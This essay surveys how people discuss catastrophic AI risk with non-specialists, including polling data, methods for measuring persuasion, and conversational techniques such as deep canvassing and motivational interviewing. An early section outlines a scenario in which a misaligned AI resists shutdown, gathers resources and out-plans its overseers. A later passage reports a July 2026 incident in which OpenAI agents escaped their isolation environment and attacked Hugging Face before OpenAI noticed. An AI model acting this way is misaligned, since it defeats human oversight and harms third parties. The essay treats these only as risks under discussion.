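# Talking with non-specialists about AI risk: non-confrontational conversation, and why changed minds often change back

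## The disagreement about AI risk and how persuasion is measured

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. In everyday speech the phrase also covers job losses, fraud and surveillance, which makes some polls hard to interpret. People who take the possibility of catastrophe seriously often try to explain it to friends, relatives and strangers, most of whom are non-specialists, meaning people who do not work on AI or its risks, whatever their education. Much of the advice for these speakers favours non-confrontational conversation, in which they ask questions, listen and offer information without trying to win an argument. To find out whether such a conversation changes anyone's mind, a researcher has to know what the listener thought beforehand and decide what counts as a change.

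### The case for and against

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* reduces the basic argument to two steps. The first is that many experts believe developers will soon build AIs far smarter and more powerful than people. The second is that there is a good chance people will not be able to control them.

Developers train a modern AI by rewarding outputs that look right, rather than writing its goals line by line. A system can learn to produce such outputs without acquiring the aims its developers intended. A capable system with the wrong aims would have reason to resist shutdown and to acquire money, computing power or influence, because those help with almost any aim. If it could also out-plan the people overseeing it, they might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

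Informed people reject different steps of this argument. Some doubt that AIs will surpass people in all areas any time soon. Good results on tests and software tasks may not carry over to running a laboratory or a company, where much of the knowledge is unwritten and physical processes limit how fast work can go. Others expect very capable AI but doubt that it will be hard to control. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised one version of this doubt in March 2026, in a public conversation with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument is that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, may be better placed than earlier kinds of AI to interpret human goals and values because they learn from human writing. The usual reply is that a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. Sceptics answer that developers will find this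 fault in weaker systems first and have time to fix it.

Some people accept that control could fail but consider extinction a remote possibility, because it would take several further failures, any of which someone might prevent. Others may accept the risk but give it less weight because they think harm from people misusing AI is nearer and more certain, or that slowing down would mean giving up too much. President Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

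Expert opinion does not settle the disagreement about AI risk. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so at least half answered 5% or less, while a minority gave much higher figures. Kestin and Soares (2026), who cite the survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, point out that researchers' estimates could err in either direction, because knowing the technical difficulties may raise them and having chosen a career in the field may lower them. The survey is also three years old, and the field has changed a great deal since. Even people who accept the 5% figure could still disagree about whether it is an emergency or a guess too uncertain to act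 on.

### What the public already believes

Many people are already worried about AI before anyone talks to them about its risks. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published by Quinnipiac University on 30 September 2026, reported that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, which the Los Angeles Times covered a week later, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

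In 2023, YouGov found that 18% of Americans were very concerned and another 28% somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. YouGov had reworded its questions after an earlier poll to avoid assuming that AI could do this, and the answers barely changed, which suggests that leading wording did not produce the result. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

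A listener's age doesn't reliably predict what they think about AI risk. In the AP-NORC poll, Americans under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. A Russian online poll of 1,800 adults in November 2026 found the reverse. In that poll, 68% of people over 60 thought that fears of AI escaping human control were justified, compared with 49% of those under 30 (Komsomolskaya Pravda, *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*, 2026).

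A listener who worries about AI may have a different worry from the speaker's. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing it. People can have both fears, and CBS News found in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. OFFNews' *75% се страхуват, че ще загубят работата си заради AI* (2026) reports a face-to-face survey of 1,002 adults in Bulgaria in October 2026. In that survey, 44% named job losses among their biggest worries about AI, and 15% named the loss of human control over important decisions.

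All of these figures come from asking people about AI directly. The results are very different when people rank AI against other issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered US voters from May and June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which is roughly nine in ten of those who thought it likely. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter can care about a third or fourth issue.

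It is even wider when respondents aren't given a list. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In September 2026, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living, and 1% the advancement of computers and technology, Gallup's closest category to AI. Gallup dates that round to 1 September, so it may not reflect the warnings AI companies gave later that month.

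People seem more likely to choose AI as a probable cause of human extinction when a survey lists it as an option. In 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, and estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. When YouGov included AI on a list the year before, about 17% picked it. The two surveys differ in other ways, but those differences should have made YouGov's figure lower, since its respondents chose fewer items each. Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations, both of which it calls speculative. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it and then find the idea plausible, or they may think of it and keep quiet for fear of looking silly.

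AI ranks higher in surveys of fear than in Gallup's polling. Chapman University asks Americans how much each item on a long list frightens them, and in spring 2026 AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy seventh, as Marketplace reported in *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Neither of these fears is about extinction. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives. That may be right, but a single poll cannot test it.

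### Measuring a change of mind

The simplest way to study persuasion is to ask people a question, hold the conversation, and ask again. Kestin and Soares did this at their Harvard event, which consisted of a short talk, a longer conversation and audience questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but only because the survey offered seven broad ranges and the middle respondent moved from one range to the next. Of the 89 respondents, 54 chose the same range both times. Someone could truthfully describe this result as a 6-point shift, a 20-point shift or no shift for most people.

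A deeper weakness of before-and-after designs is that people's views change anyway. Little can happen in the outside world during a one-hour event, but a great deal can over months. Anyone who had talked to a group of American liberals about AI risk in 2023 and surveyed them again in 2026 would probably have found them more worried, and could easily have credited the talk with a change caused by the news.

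Researchers get around this with a randomised trial. They randomly assign people either to have the conversation or to a control group, which has no conversation or one about something unrelated. The two groups should therefore be alike on average, and the same news reaches both. The persuasive effect is the difference in attitude between the groups.

Suppose two groups both start at 40 on a 0–100 scale of concern about AI risk, and only the first has a conversation about it. Afterward, the first group is at 50 and the control group is at 43. A before-and-after survey of the first group would show a gain of 10 points, but the control group gained 3 points without the conversation, so the persuasive effect is 7 points. Three months later, the first group is at 48 and the control group is at 46. The effect is now 2 points, and retention, the share of the immediate effect that remains, is 2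 divided by 7, or 29%. A researcher who had followed only the first group would see it 8 points above its starting level and conclude that most of the change had survived. Effects usually shrink over time, which is called decay.

An average shift of seven points could mean that everyone shifted a little, or that one person in ten shifted by 70 points and nobody else changed. The average is also an estimate with a margin of error. If the margin on the later figure is 3 points either way, the true remaining effect could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 5 points, so anywhere from none to about 70% of the original change may have lasted. Small studies therefore provide little evidence about how long a change lasts, even when they detect the change itself.

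Randomised trials can still mismeasure persuasion. People who have just heard someone argue that AI is dangerous can guess which answer the researcher hopes for, and some will give it out of politeness. Psychologists call this a demand effect. A control group that had no conversation doesn't feel the same pressure, so the comparison between the groups counts politeness as persuasion. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have raised the second set of answers at Harvard, and they note that anonymous polling reduces the problem without removing it. Researchers can reduce it further by presenting the survey as a separate study, sent by someone else some days later. Dropouts can also bias the results. Forty people at Harvard answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to skip the second, the remaining answers exaggerate the shift. The same can happen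 in a randomised trial when more people drop out of one group than the other.

None of these measures shows whether the listener ended up closer to the truth. A rise of 7 points is an improvement only if the listener wasn't worried enough to begin with, and that is hard to know because researchers disagree about the risk.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Studies of persuasion also differ in what they try to change. A belief is what someone takes to be true, for example that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction. Concern is how much that troubles them, and ranking AI among one's top issues is a strong form of it. Support for a policy is approval of something a government or company might do. Action is what the person then does, such as writing to a representative, giving money or changing a vote.

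A Quinnipiac poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 13% of respondents must support the standards without much of that concern. They may want protection from fraud, or think that any powerful product needs testing. Support for a safety policy is therefore weak evidence that a person believes the argument for AI risk, and a speaker who wants the policy may not need to convince people of the argument.

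Going from concern to action is harder. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the AP interviewed for its poll, brought up the film *Terminator* and then said there was nothing he could really do to control where AI goes. Someone who believes that can be very worried and do nothing without contradicting themselves. An action also doesn't always reveal the belief behind it. More than half of voters in the 2026 US midterm elections called AI data centers a major factor, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), but earlier CBS polling had traced much of the scepticism about them to the environment and local resources. To find out whether a conversation about AI risk led to action, researchers have to count letters, donations or sign-ups in both groups, because people promise to do these things far more readily than they do them.

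## Deciding what the conversation is for

Persuading a friend to write to their representative about AI is harder than just answering the friend's question, and behaviour that suits one task can ruin the other. A conversation can also go wrong because the two people want different things and neither has noticed.

### Four possible aims

The most modest aim is to answer a question. If a friend asks whether an AI could really escape human control, the speaker explains how that might happen and how sure anyone can be. This takes accuracy and the restraint to stop once the friend has an answer. The speaker has succeeded even if the friend is no more worried than before.

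Helping someone reason about AI risk takes longer. The speaker has to present the objections as fairly as the arguments and accept whatever conclusion the listener reaches. For example, *ASI existential risk*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), takes a scenario involving biological weapons and improves it step by step in response to criticism. Its stated purpose is to show how arguments and counterarguments about the risk usually go, not to convince anyone to worry.

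A speaker who wants to change the listener's view needs good grounds for thinking their own view is better, and has to know the subject well enough to answer objections. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, they should admit that this is far above the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

A speaker who prompts a listener to act takes on some responsibility for what the listener then does. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes an extreme case. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a campaign group. PauseAI condemned the attack. One arrest is very weak evidence about the effect of ordinary conversations, since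 most American adults report some concern about AI and human survival and almost none of them attack anyone. But a speaker who tells a frightened person that everyone will die, and then offers nothing to do about it, is careless with that person. Speakers who want action should have a specific, lawful and manageable step in mind, and should be honest about how little one person's step may achieve.

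These aims conflict. A speaker determined to change a listener's mind will be tempted to leave out the best counterargument, which the listener most needs in order to reason well. A sensible default is to start with the aim the listener has invited, usually answering a question, and to go further only if the listener shows interest.

### Answering what the listener wants to know

One approach treats the conversation as a way to help the listener find something out. *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat from AI*, a guide on the online forum LessWrong, describes this approach for one-to-one conversations. The speaker starts by assuming that the listener is smart and that a missing fact or inference explains why they aren't worried. The speaker tries to work out what is missing, mostly by paying close attention to the listener's questions and reactions, and then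 explains only as much of it as the listener wants to learn at that moment.

Suppose a listener asks why nobody could just unplug a dangerous AI. A speaker following the guide would answer that question, perhaps by explaining that a capable system might copy itself to other computers first, whereas a speaker with a prepared talk might start with how developers train models. The first speaker would then check whether unplugging was the real doubt. The listener may instead have meant that the company would surely notice in time, and the speaker could then point to a recent incident. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it.

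The guide calls for strict honesty. A speaker who doesn't understand machine learning and is relying on experts should say so. When a perfect reply comes to mind, the speaker should check that it is true before saying it, and should retract anything that turns out to be wrong. The reasoning is partly tactical. People who want to play down the risk have more money to spend on misleading arguments, so people who are worried about it can win only if the truth supports them. This tactic works only if the worried people are right, but the duty not to mislead a friend applies even if they are wrong.

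An honest speaker can concede a lot. A review in Lawfare of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI the aims its developers intend, whether an AI with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. "I don't know, and I don't think anyone does" is an accurate reply to all three.

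The guide pays close attention to the listener, but it is also about persuasion. It opens with a claim to be good at convincing people, and its last words include the instruction "Convince." The post's web address carries a milder title, *How to talk to people about AI threat*. More importantly, the method assumes that the listener is the one who lacks knowledge. The speaker should consider being wrong about the listener or about which words to use, and should check each claim before making it, but no step covers what to do if the listener turns out to be right about AI.

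Sceptics about AI risk are sometimes not missing any facts. *AI Safety* (2024) is a sceptic's account of discussing the subject with two people named Jeffrey and Eli. The sceptic generally accepted their description of the present world, but had doubts about the future, which people are very bad at predicting, and about superintelligence, which seemed hard to reason about as a concept. The sceptic also doubted that AI systems would meaningfully outperform existing teams and companies, and expected AIs that worked together to improve themselves to run into the same friction as any large group. A speaker could usefully discuss any of these doubts, but could not resolve them by supplying information.

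A speaker can also ask which part of the argument the listener rejects. *Where Do YOU Get Off the Doom Train?* (Shapira, 2026) lists eleven "stops", or reasons people reject the case for catastrophe, including the beliefs that human-level AI isn't coming soon, that AI won't be a physical threat, that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and that developers have a safe process. The list helps locate a disagreement, although the train metaphor implies that catastrophe is the correct conclusion and that every doubt stops short of it. The last stop is the view that the whole way of thinking about doom is unsound, and better answers to the other ten objections won't persuade someone who holds it.

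The evidence that this approach helps comes mainly from people who use it. *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat* (Samin, 2025) describes a chatbot that grew out of conversations with everyone from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff, and a similar habit of watching for what they were missing. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the same post is titled *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, where "pilling" is slang for converting. The chatbot asks users how helpful its messages are. A high rating would show that people liked an explanation, which is some evidence that it served them well but hardly any evidence of a lasting or justified change of mind.

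### Häggström's talks with friends

Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, has written and spoken about AI risk for years. On *Crunch Time for Humanity*, the English-language blog on the subject that he announced in November 2025, he published an essay about a recurring friction with friends who don't believe in the risk. The essay opens with an invitation he received to join a panel called "AI: opportunities and fears". He agreed on condition that the organisers change "fears" to "risks", because he wanted to discuss facts rather than feelings, but he can't set such a condition when he talks with friends.

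The conversation usually starts with a friend asking what he has been up to. He answers truthfully, and the answer is bleak, since he refuses to play down the danger or pretend that his own efforts have achieved much. The friend gets kinder as his account gets darker. This annoys him, because the friend has started treating his state of mind as the problem, and he feels bad about being annoyed by kindness. The friend doesn't think AI risk is real, so his distress is the only thing left to help with. Even if the friend never says that it must be hard to live with such a fear, he can tell from subtler cues.

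Häggström has tried several responses. Changing the subject is the smoothest, but he thinks the matter is too important to drop for the sake of comfort. He has also tried ignoring the friend's sympathy and talking about what governments and others could do. The friend, who sees no problem to solve, then asks "What about China?" and "What about Trump?", and brings up market forces. Häggström considers these questions valid and extremely difficult. Even a moderately clever person playing devil's advocate can win that exchange, conclude that he has no workable plan, and wonder why he keeps bringing up AI risk.

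His remaining option is to tell the friend that he is talking about a danger to the world while they are talking about its effect on his mind. He grants that he might feel better if he thought about AI less, but the suggestion offends him, because dulling his judgement with religion or opium would do nothing about the risk. He also repeatedly points out that everyone faces the same danger, so the friend has as much reason as he does to work on the problem. At least one of these conversations turned sour. He ends the essay unsure what to do, since he wants to keep such talks pleasant but also never to miss a chance to convince someone.

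Those two wishes explain much of the difficulty. The friend asked a friendly question about his life, and he wants to use his answer to change their view of the future. The debate about China also confuses whether the risk is real with whether he has a plan to address it. A problem can be real even when nobody has a solution, so his lack of a plan is no evidence against the risk. But an unconvinced friend has little reason to separate the two questions unless he does so first.

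One reader of the essay objected that the remark about the boat takes for granted what the friend denies, and so implies that the friend's opinion doesn't count. The reader suggested treating AI risk openly as a premise and discussing what would follow if it were true. Häggström replied that the talks have usually reached that stage already, and that he would much rather discuss whether the premise is true. He wrote that someone who rejects a premise but plays along with it can hardly avoid sounding condescending, and that he had come to think this condescension caused most of the friction. He didn't blame his friends. If a deeply religious person feared that a sibling in a same-sex relationship would go to hell, and asked him for advice on that assumption, he would probably sound condescending too.

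Another reader thought the whole situation looked like evangelism from the outside, because the speaker warns of an imminent danger from an unseen power and needs everyone to convert. In this reader's view, someone approached by an evangelist for another religion would be sympathetic without taking the message seriously, and would lose sympathy if the evangelist never stopped. The reader advised speakers to argue for modest background assumptions and to leave themselves open to criticism. Häggström accepted that talk resembling the salvation of souls puts people off. He said he now worried mostly about whether the people alive today would survive into the 2030s and 2040s.

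The readers also disagreed about whether asking questions is more respectful than arguing. Someone had proposed that speakers stop trying to persuade and instead ask questions that get the other person to think the situation through. A critic answered that the speaker still wants the listener to believe in AI risk, so a rational listener should be as wary of the questions as of an open argument. Another reader replied that some explanations give people something to think about without trying to defeat anyone, and that a person who hears all communication as persuasion will treat everyone as an opponent.

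The critic is right about questions meant to lead the listener to a planned answer. A speaker who asks them is arguing, and disguising the argument deprives the listener of a reason to be cautious. But people also ask questions because they want to know the answer. When the listener says something unexpected, a speaker who wanted to know gets curious about it, while one who was trying to persuade steers back to the intended conclusion. Someone with a strong view can be honest by saying so at the start, for example, "I'm quite worried about this, and I'd like to know what you think."

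### Signs that a conversation is failing

A conversation about AI risk can turn into consolation without the speaker noticing, because being consoled is pleasant. The listener stops asking about AI and starts asking how the speaker sleeps. The speaker can answer briefly and truthfully, thank them, and then ask what they think of the risk. This returns the conversation to the premise, which Häggström would rather discuss. If the listener would rather not, the speaker can accept the kindness and change the subject. The listener may also be right that the speaker is not doing well.

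The LessWrong guide allows a speaker to return to a point they broke off to explain something else, but treats going in circles as a sign that something has gone badly wrong. The remedy is to pause, listen, and either look for a deeper reason behind the disagreement or try another line of argument. It can help to ask the listener to put the speaker's claim in their own words. If they restate it accurately and still reject it, repeating it is pointless. A reply to a writer called Prometheus on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that topics which sound hackneyed to people who have spent years in these communities are new to most of the public. Sounding tired of a question is therefore unfair to a listener who may be asking it for the first time.

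When a listener keeps raising questions like "What about China?", the speaker can ask whether a good answer would change the listener's mind about the danger. If it would, the listener deserves the best answer available, including an admission that nobody has a complete one. If it wouldn't, China isn't the real objection, and the speaker can ask what is.

Speakers can be condescending, just as listeners can. In the discussion of Häggström's essay, one reader said the basic case for AI risk was so obvious that people who see practically no risk must have some irrational motive, often a subconscious one. Another described an open-minded philosophy professor whom students and colleagues had tried to convince of many strange things over the years. The professor had many doubts about AI risk, some of which needed long discussions of their own. The first reader responded by giving more weight to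 the possibility that people are simply bad at reasoning. The warning sign is that the speaker is explaining the listener's psychology instead of answering their argument. A speaker who notices this can go back to the listener's last point and either answer it or grant it.

Talking about AI risk can distress both people. In TechRadar's *I tried to reassure a friend about AI at a party*, the technology journalist Lance Ulanoff describes a friend who asked him when AI would take over and when people might come to love robots. He usually calms people by breaking a technology into parts they can understand. This time he talked for about half an hour without finding an argument that would comfort her. By the end they were worrying about their children, and he left rattled himself. The friend later told someone that he had made her feel better, then laughed and admitted that he hadn't. More detail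 rarely helps once a listener is frightened. The speaker can stop adding arguments, say which parts are uncertain, and ask whether the listener wants to carry on. Promising that everything will be fine would be dishonest if the speaker doesn't believe it.

It is time to stop when the listener asks to drop the subject, when a new approach leads back to the same exchange, or when the speaker notices that they mainly want to win. Häggström's fear of wasting an opportunity makes stopping hard, but his own history should ease that fear. By his account, his estimate of the time left until transformative AI began to shrink around 2019, but he took the prospect of its arriving within years seriously only in early 2023, after coming into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI. That change took about four years even though he was a professor who already studied emerging technologies, so a friend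 who is unmoved after one dinner isn't being stubborn.

### Whether a layperson should resist the argument

Even a courteous and truthful speaker faces the objection that a listener may be right to ignore arguments they can't check. The blogger Scott Alexander called this policy "epistemic learned helplessness" in a January 2013 essay, which he reposted as *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). In it he recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. The book seemed obviously correct to him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other fringe authors, who were almost as persuasive but contradicted one another. Since most of them had to be wrong, he concluded that feeling convinced was worthless as evidence in that field, and he decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

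By Bayes' rule, when someone hears a convincing argument for a claim, they should multiply their odds that the claim is true by a ratio. The ratio is how often true claims come with arguments that convincing, divided by how often false claims do. A listener who gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance starts at odds of 1 to 19. If clever people can argue equally well for true and false claims, the ratio is 1 and the listener should stay at 5%. If true claims come with such arguments twice as often, the odds become 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. A brilliant argument may therefore justify only a small change, or none, in someone who can't tell good arguments from bad ones.

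Alexander thinks that most people are right to behave this way most of the time, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything. He admits that people who don't behave this way, though more likely to become cranks or terrorists, are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. One of Häggström's readers went much further and argued that most people should refuse to believe in AI risk whatever anyone tells them.

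That goes too far, because the policy concerns how convincing an argument feels, and a listener can have other evidence. Alexander deferred to the experts, who agreed with one another about Velikovsky, but experts on AI disagree about catastrophe. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called an estimate above 10% for human extinction within a decade "not unreasonable". It also cites the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to news coverage that treats people in the industry as the experts on this question. Someone who defers to the experts on AI therefore ends up uncertain about the risk rather than dismissing it.

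Alexander now argues publicly that AI is dangerous. He challenged Steven Pinker to a live debate on the subject, then agreed with him that such debates are bad for finding the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he instead answers Pinker's objections one by one. This is consistent with the earlier essay, in which he distrusted his own reasoning only in fields that he knew little about and that were notorious for deceptive arguments. A speaker who takes the earlier essay seriously will rely less on eloquence. They can point to things the listener can check, name a good critic as well as a good advocate, and give the listener time to decide.

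### Whether the speaker is selling a worldview

A related charge is that the speaker is offering far more than an argument. In Vox's *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, Sigal Samuel found *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* alarmingly compelling, then found writers who see AI as a normal technology, like electricity, compelling too. She trained in philosophy and can usually weigh two arguments against each other, but these two views were like the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, and she could see only one at a time. She concluded that they were worldviews, in which assumptions, ways of reading evidence, predictions and values fit together so closely that someone looking at the whole may not notice one faulty part.

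Other critics find the pattern of these warnings suspicious. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places AI in a line of predicted catastrophes that includes nuclear war, overpopulation and global warming, none of which has ended civilisation. Thelot, in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares the warnings with religious prophecy and finds them more interesting as an expression of old anxieties than as a guide to policy. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the theory cannot be tested. They write that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

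The history of failed predictions is a fair reason to start with a low estimate, but not with zero, because people can only look back on a past in which humanity survived. The idea's resemblance to prophecy may explain why it attracts some people, but doesn't show whether it is true. The complaint about testing is stronger against claims about superintelligence than against claims about existing systems. The Hugging Face attack, which came eight months after Barnett and his co-authors published their essay, showed that AI agents can coordinate in ways their developer had not anticipated and do real damage before the developer notices, though it was not a plot to kill everyone.

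A person can be concerned about AI risk without accepting a whole worldview. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* recalls that as AI safety grew, plenty of newcomers to the field rejected the outlook of the book's authors. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* makes a deliberately minimal argument that superintelligence will probably arrive at some point, that nobody can be confident it will be safe, and that uncertainty about something so serious is reason enough for care. Sceptics can reply that an argument from high stakes can justify almost anything, and Alexander lists one such argument, Pascal's mugging, among the ideas that even very clever people sensibly decline to act on. The minimal argument therefore works only if the risk is more than negligible, and the speaker has to defend that claim. Presenting the claims one at a time lets the listener accept some and reject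 others, which is hard to do with a worldview.

Speakers should also be wary of their own sense of candour. *Book Review*, on Alexander's blog, describes a split between campaigners who favour a moderate message and those who favour a blunt one. Both groups say they are only being honest, and both believe their honest view is also the better publicity. When speakers see such an advantage in their honest view, it is worth checking whether they held the view before they saw the advantage.

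The speaker also has a duty to be open to being wrong. The reader who compared AI warnings with evangelism asked why a listener should be willing to change their beliefs if the speaker isn't. Another reader objected that beliefs are supposed to describe reality, so nobody can honestly change one as a courtesy. Openness is compatible with both points if it means considering what the listener says and revising when it is good, without promising to compromise. A speaker can test their own openness by naming something that would lower their estimate of the risk. Hearing from people who disagree also helps. Häggström asked that only readers who already accepted the risk comment on his essay, because comments from other readers would add to the friction he was describing. That request is understandable in a piece about his feelings, but making a habit of it would exclude the people most likely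 to notice a mistake.

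## Methods that begin with questions and listening

Gay rights campaigners developed deep canvassing, addiction counsellors developed motivational interviewing, and atheists developed street epistemology. In all three methods, the listener does most of the thinking. None was designed for AI risk, but a speaker can still borrow from all of them, and it helps to know what each step was originally for.

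### Deep canvassing

In deep canvassing, a campaigner talks with a stranger on the doorstep or by telephone, and both tell personal stories without judging each other. The method began after California voters passed Proposition 8, a ban on same-sex marriage, in 2008. David Fleischer, an organiser on the losing side, wanted to understand the result, so he listened to people who had voted for the ban (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). According to the Leading Change Network, a group for community organisers, he and his colleagues canvassed 100,000 people in conversations of 10 to 20 minutes. They found that a canvasser who was curious and willing to be vulnerable could move the conversation from a person's opinion to the experience behind it.

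The Democratic Party of Bernalillo County's *Deep Canvassing Primer* says an ordinary political canvass lasts under two minutes, most of which the canvasser spends delivering a message. A deep canvass averages ten minutes, and the voter does more of the talking and draws their own conclusions.

The canvasser starts by asking the person to rate how they feel about an issue, typically from 0 to 10, and why they chose that number. The two then exchange stories that bear on the issue, and the canvasser shows interest in whatever the person says, including hostile remarks. At the end, the canvasser asks for the number again. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Deep Canvassing Handout* (2024) uses a scale from 1 to 10 and asks for a rating three times. The canvasser asks for the second rating after telling a story about someone the issue affects. If the rating has changed, the canvasser asks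 why the new number feels right. If it hasn't, the canvasser asks how the story makes the person feel. The canvasser waits until near the end to explain briefly how they reached their own position, without arguing for it.

Broockman and Kalla (2016) studied a version that campaigners used in Miami to reduce prejudice against transgender people. Canvassers told voters that they might have to decide whether to repeal a local anti-discrimination law, asked for their views, and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. The canvassers then asked voters about a time when others had judged them negatively for being different, and encouraged them to use that experience to understand the lives of transgender people. Finally, they asked voters whether the conversation had changed their minds, and how.

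Broockman and Kalla had reason to expect this to work, because laboratory studies suggested that attitudes last longer when people have thought hard about them and that imagining the world from someone else's position reduces prejudice. They acknowledged that their experiment could not show whether either process was responsible.

In a later paper, *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2019) argue that people resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image, since giving way means admitting a mistake and feeling open to manipulation. Someone who listens without judging makes both less threatening. Stories help because they are harder to rebut than arguments. If a canvasser says that immigrants are a small share of the population, the voter can answer that they still compete for jobs, but there is no obvious rebuttal to an account of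 what happened to a friend. With less to defend against, the voter may start making the other side's case aloud, and people find their own arguments the least threatening.

But the canvassers in that study did more than listen. After the stories, they corrected common misconceptions and explained why they supported the policy.

### Motivational interviewing

The psychologist William Miller first described motivational interviewing in 1983 as a way of working with problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. It is for people who want to change and also want to stay as they are. The doctor aims to help the patient resolve that ambivalence rather than to solve the patient's problem, according to FPM (2019), a journal for family doctors.

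The theory behind motivational interviewing is that advice often backfires on someone who is undecided. A smoker already knows reasons to quit and reasons to carry on. When a doctor argues for quitting, the smoker responds with the reasons to carry on, and hears themselves defending smoking. A motivational interviewer tries instead to get the smoker to voice the reasons for quitting, which counsellors call "change talk". The interviewer is gentle but not neutral, and *MC7A Motivational Interviewing* (University of Washington, 2025) describes the method as working towards positive behaviour change.

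Counsellors remember the four basic skills by the acronym OARS, for open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries. An open question is one that a person can't answer with yes or no. The Tasmanian Department of Health's *Tools for motivational interviewing* gives the example "What do you like about smoking?", which lets patients talk about the side of their ambivalence that they would expect to have to hide from a health service. Foundry's *OARS and Motivational Interviewing* (2023) contrasts the interviewer with a lawyer in cross-examination, who knows the answers in advance, and recommends that the interviewer do well under half of the talking. *Motivational Interviewing*, from ISSUP, an international society for people who work on substance use, suggests asking open questions often but not exclusively.

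An affirmation is a truthful comment on a person's strengths or efforts, such as "You've been working really hard to quit drinking." According to Foundry, people who receive affirmation feel less need to defend their worth, which leaves them freer to examine themselves. A reflection is a guess about what the person means, phrased as a statement. The simplest kind repeats their words, while a more complex one adds something they implied. The person can correct the guess if it is wrong. In a summary, the listener brings together what the person has said, including the parts that conflict, and invites them to add anything missing.

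Interviewers also ask permission before raising a subject. *Key Communication Skills & Strategies*, a University of Washington textbook for medical students, suggests opening with "Could we talk for a few minutes about your (behavior)?" Before giving information, the interviewer finds out what the person already knows and asks whether they would like to hear more. The interviewer then offers a small amount and asks what the person makes of it. This may be the most useful part of the method for a speaker on AI risk, because it lets them contribute facts without lecturing.

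### Street epistemology

Street epistemology applies epistemology, the study of knowledge and what justifies belief, to ordinary conversation. The questioner asks how confident someone is in a belief and what that confidence rests on. The philosopher Peter Boghossian introduced the method in *A Manual for Creating Atheists* (2013), and its early practitioners mostly questioned religious believers, but it is now used for beliefs of any kind. Street Epistemology's *Rogue AI* (2025) describes it as a technique for helping people examine their beliefs through thoughtful questioning, although the post is about building such habits into AI systems, not about talking to people who doubt that AI is dangerous.

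The questioner and the other person first agree on the exact claim they are discussing. "AI is dangerous" could refer to fraud, unemployment or extinction, so two people can argue about it without discussing the same thing. The questioner then asks how confident the other person is that the claim is true, from 0 to 10 or as a percentage.

The questioner then asks for the main reason for that confidence. People often give a reason that sounds respectable instead of the one that matters to them, so the questioner also asks whether their confidence rating would fall if the reason turned out to be wrong. If it would stay the same, the belief rests on something else.

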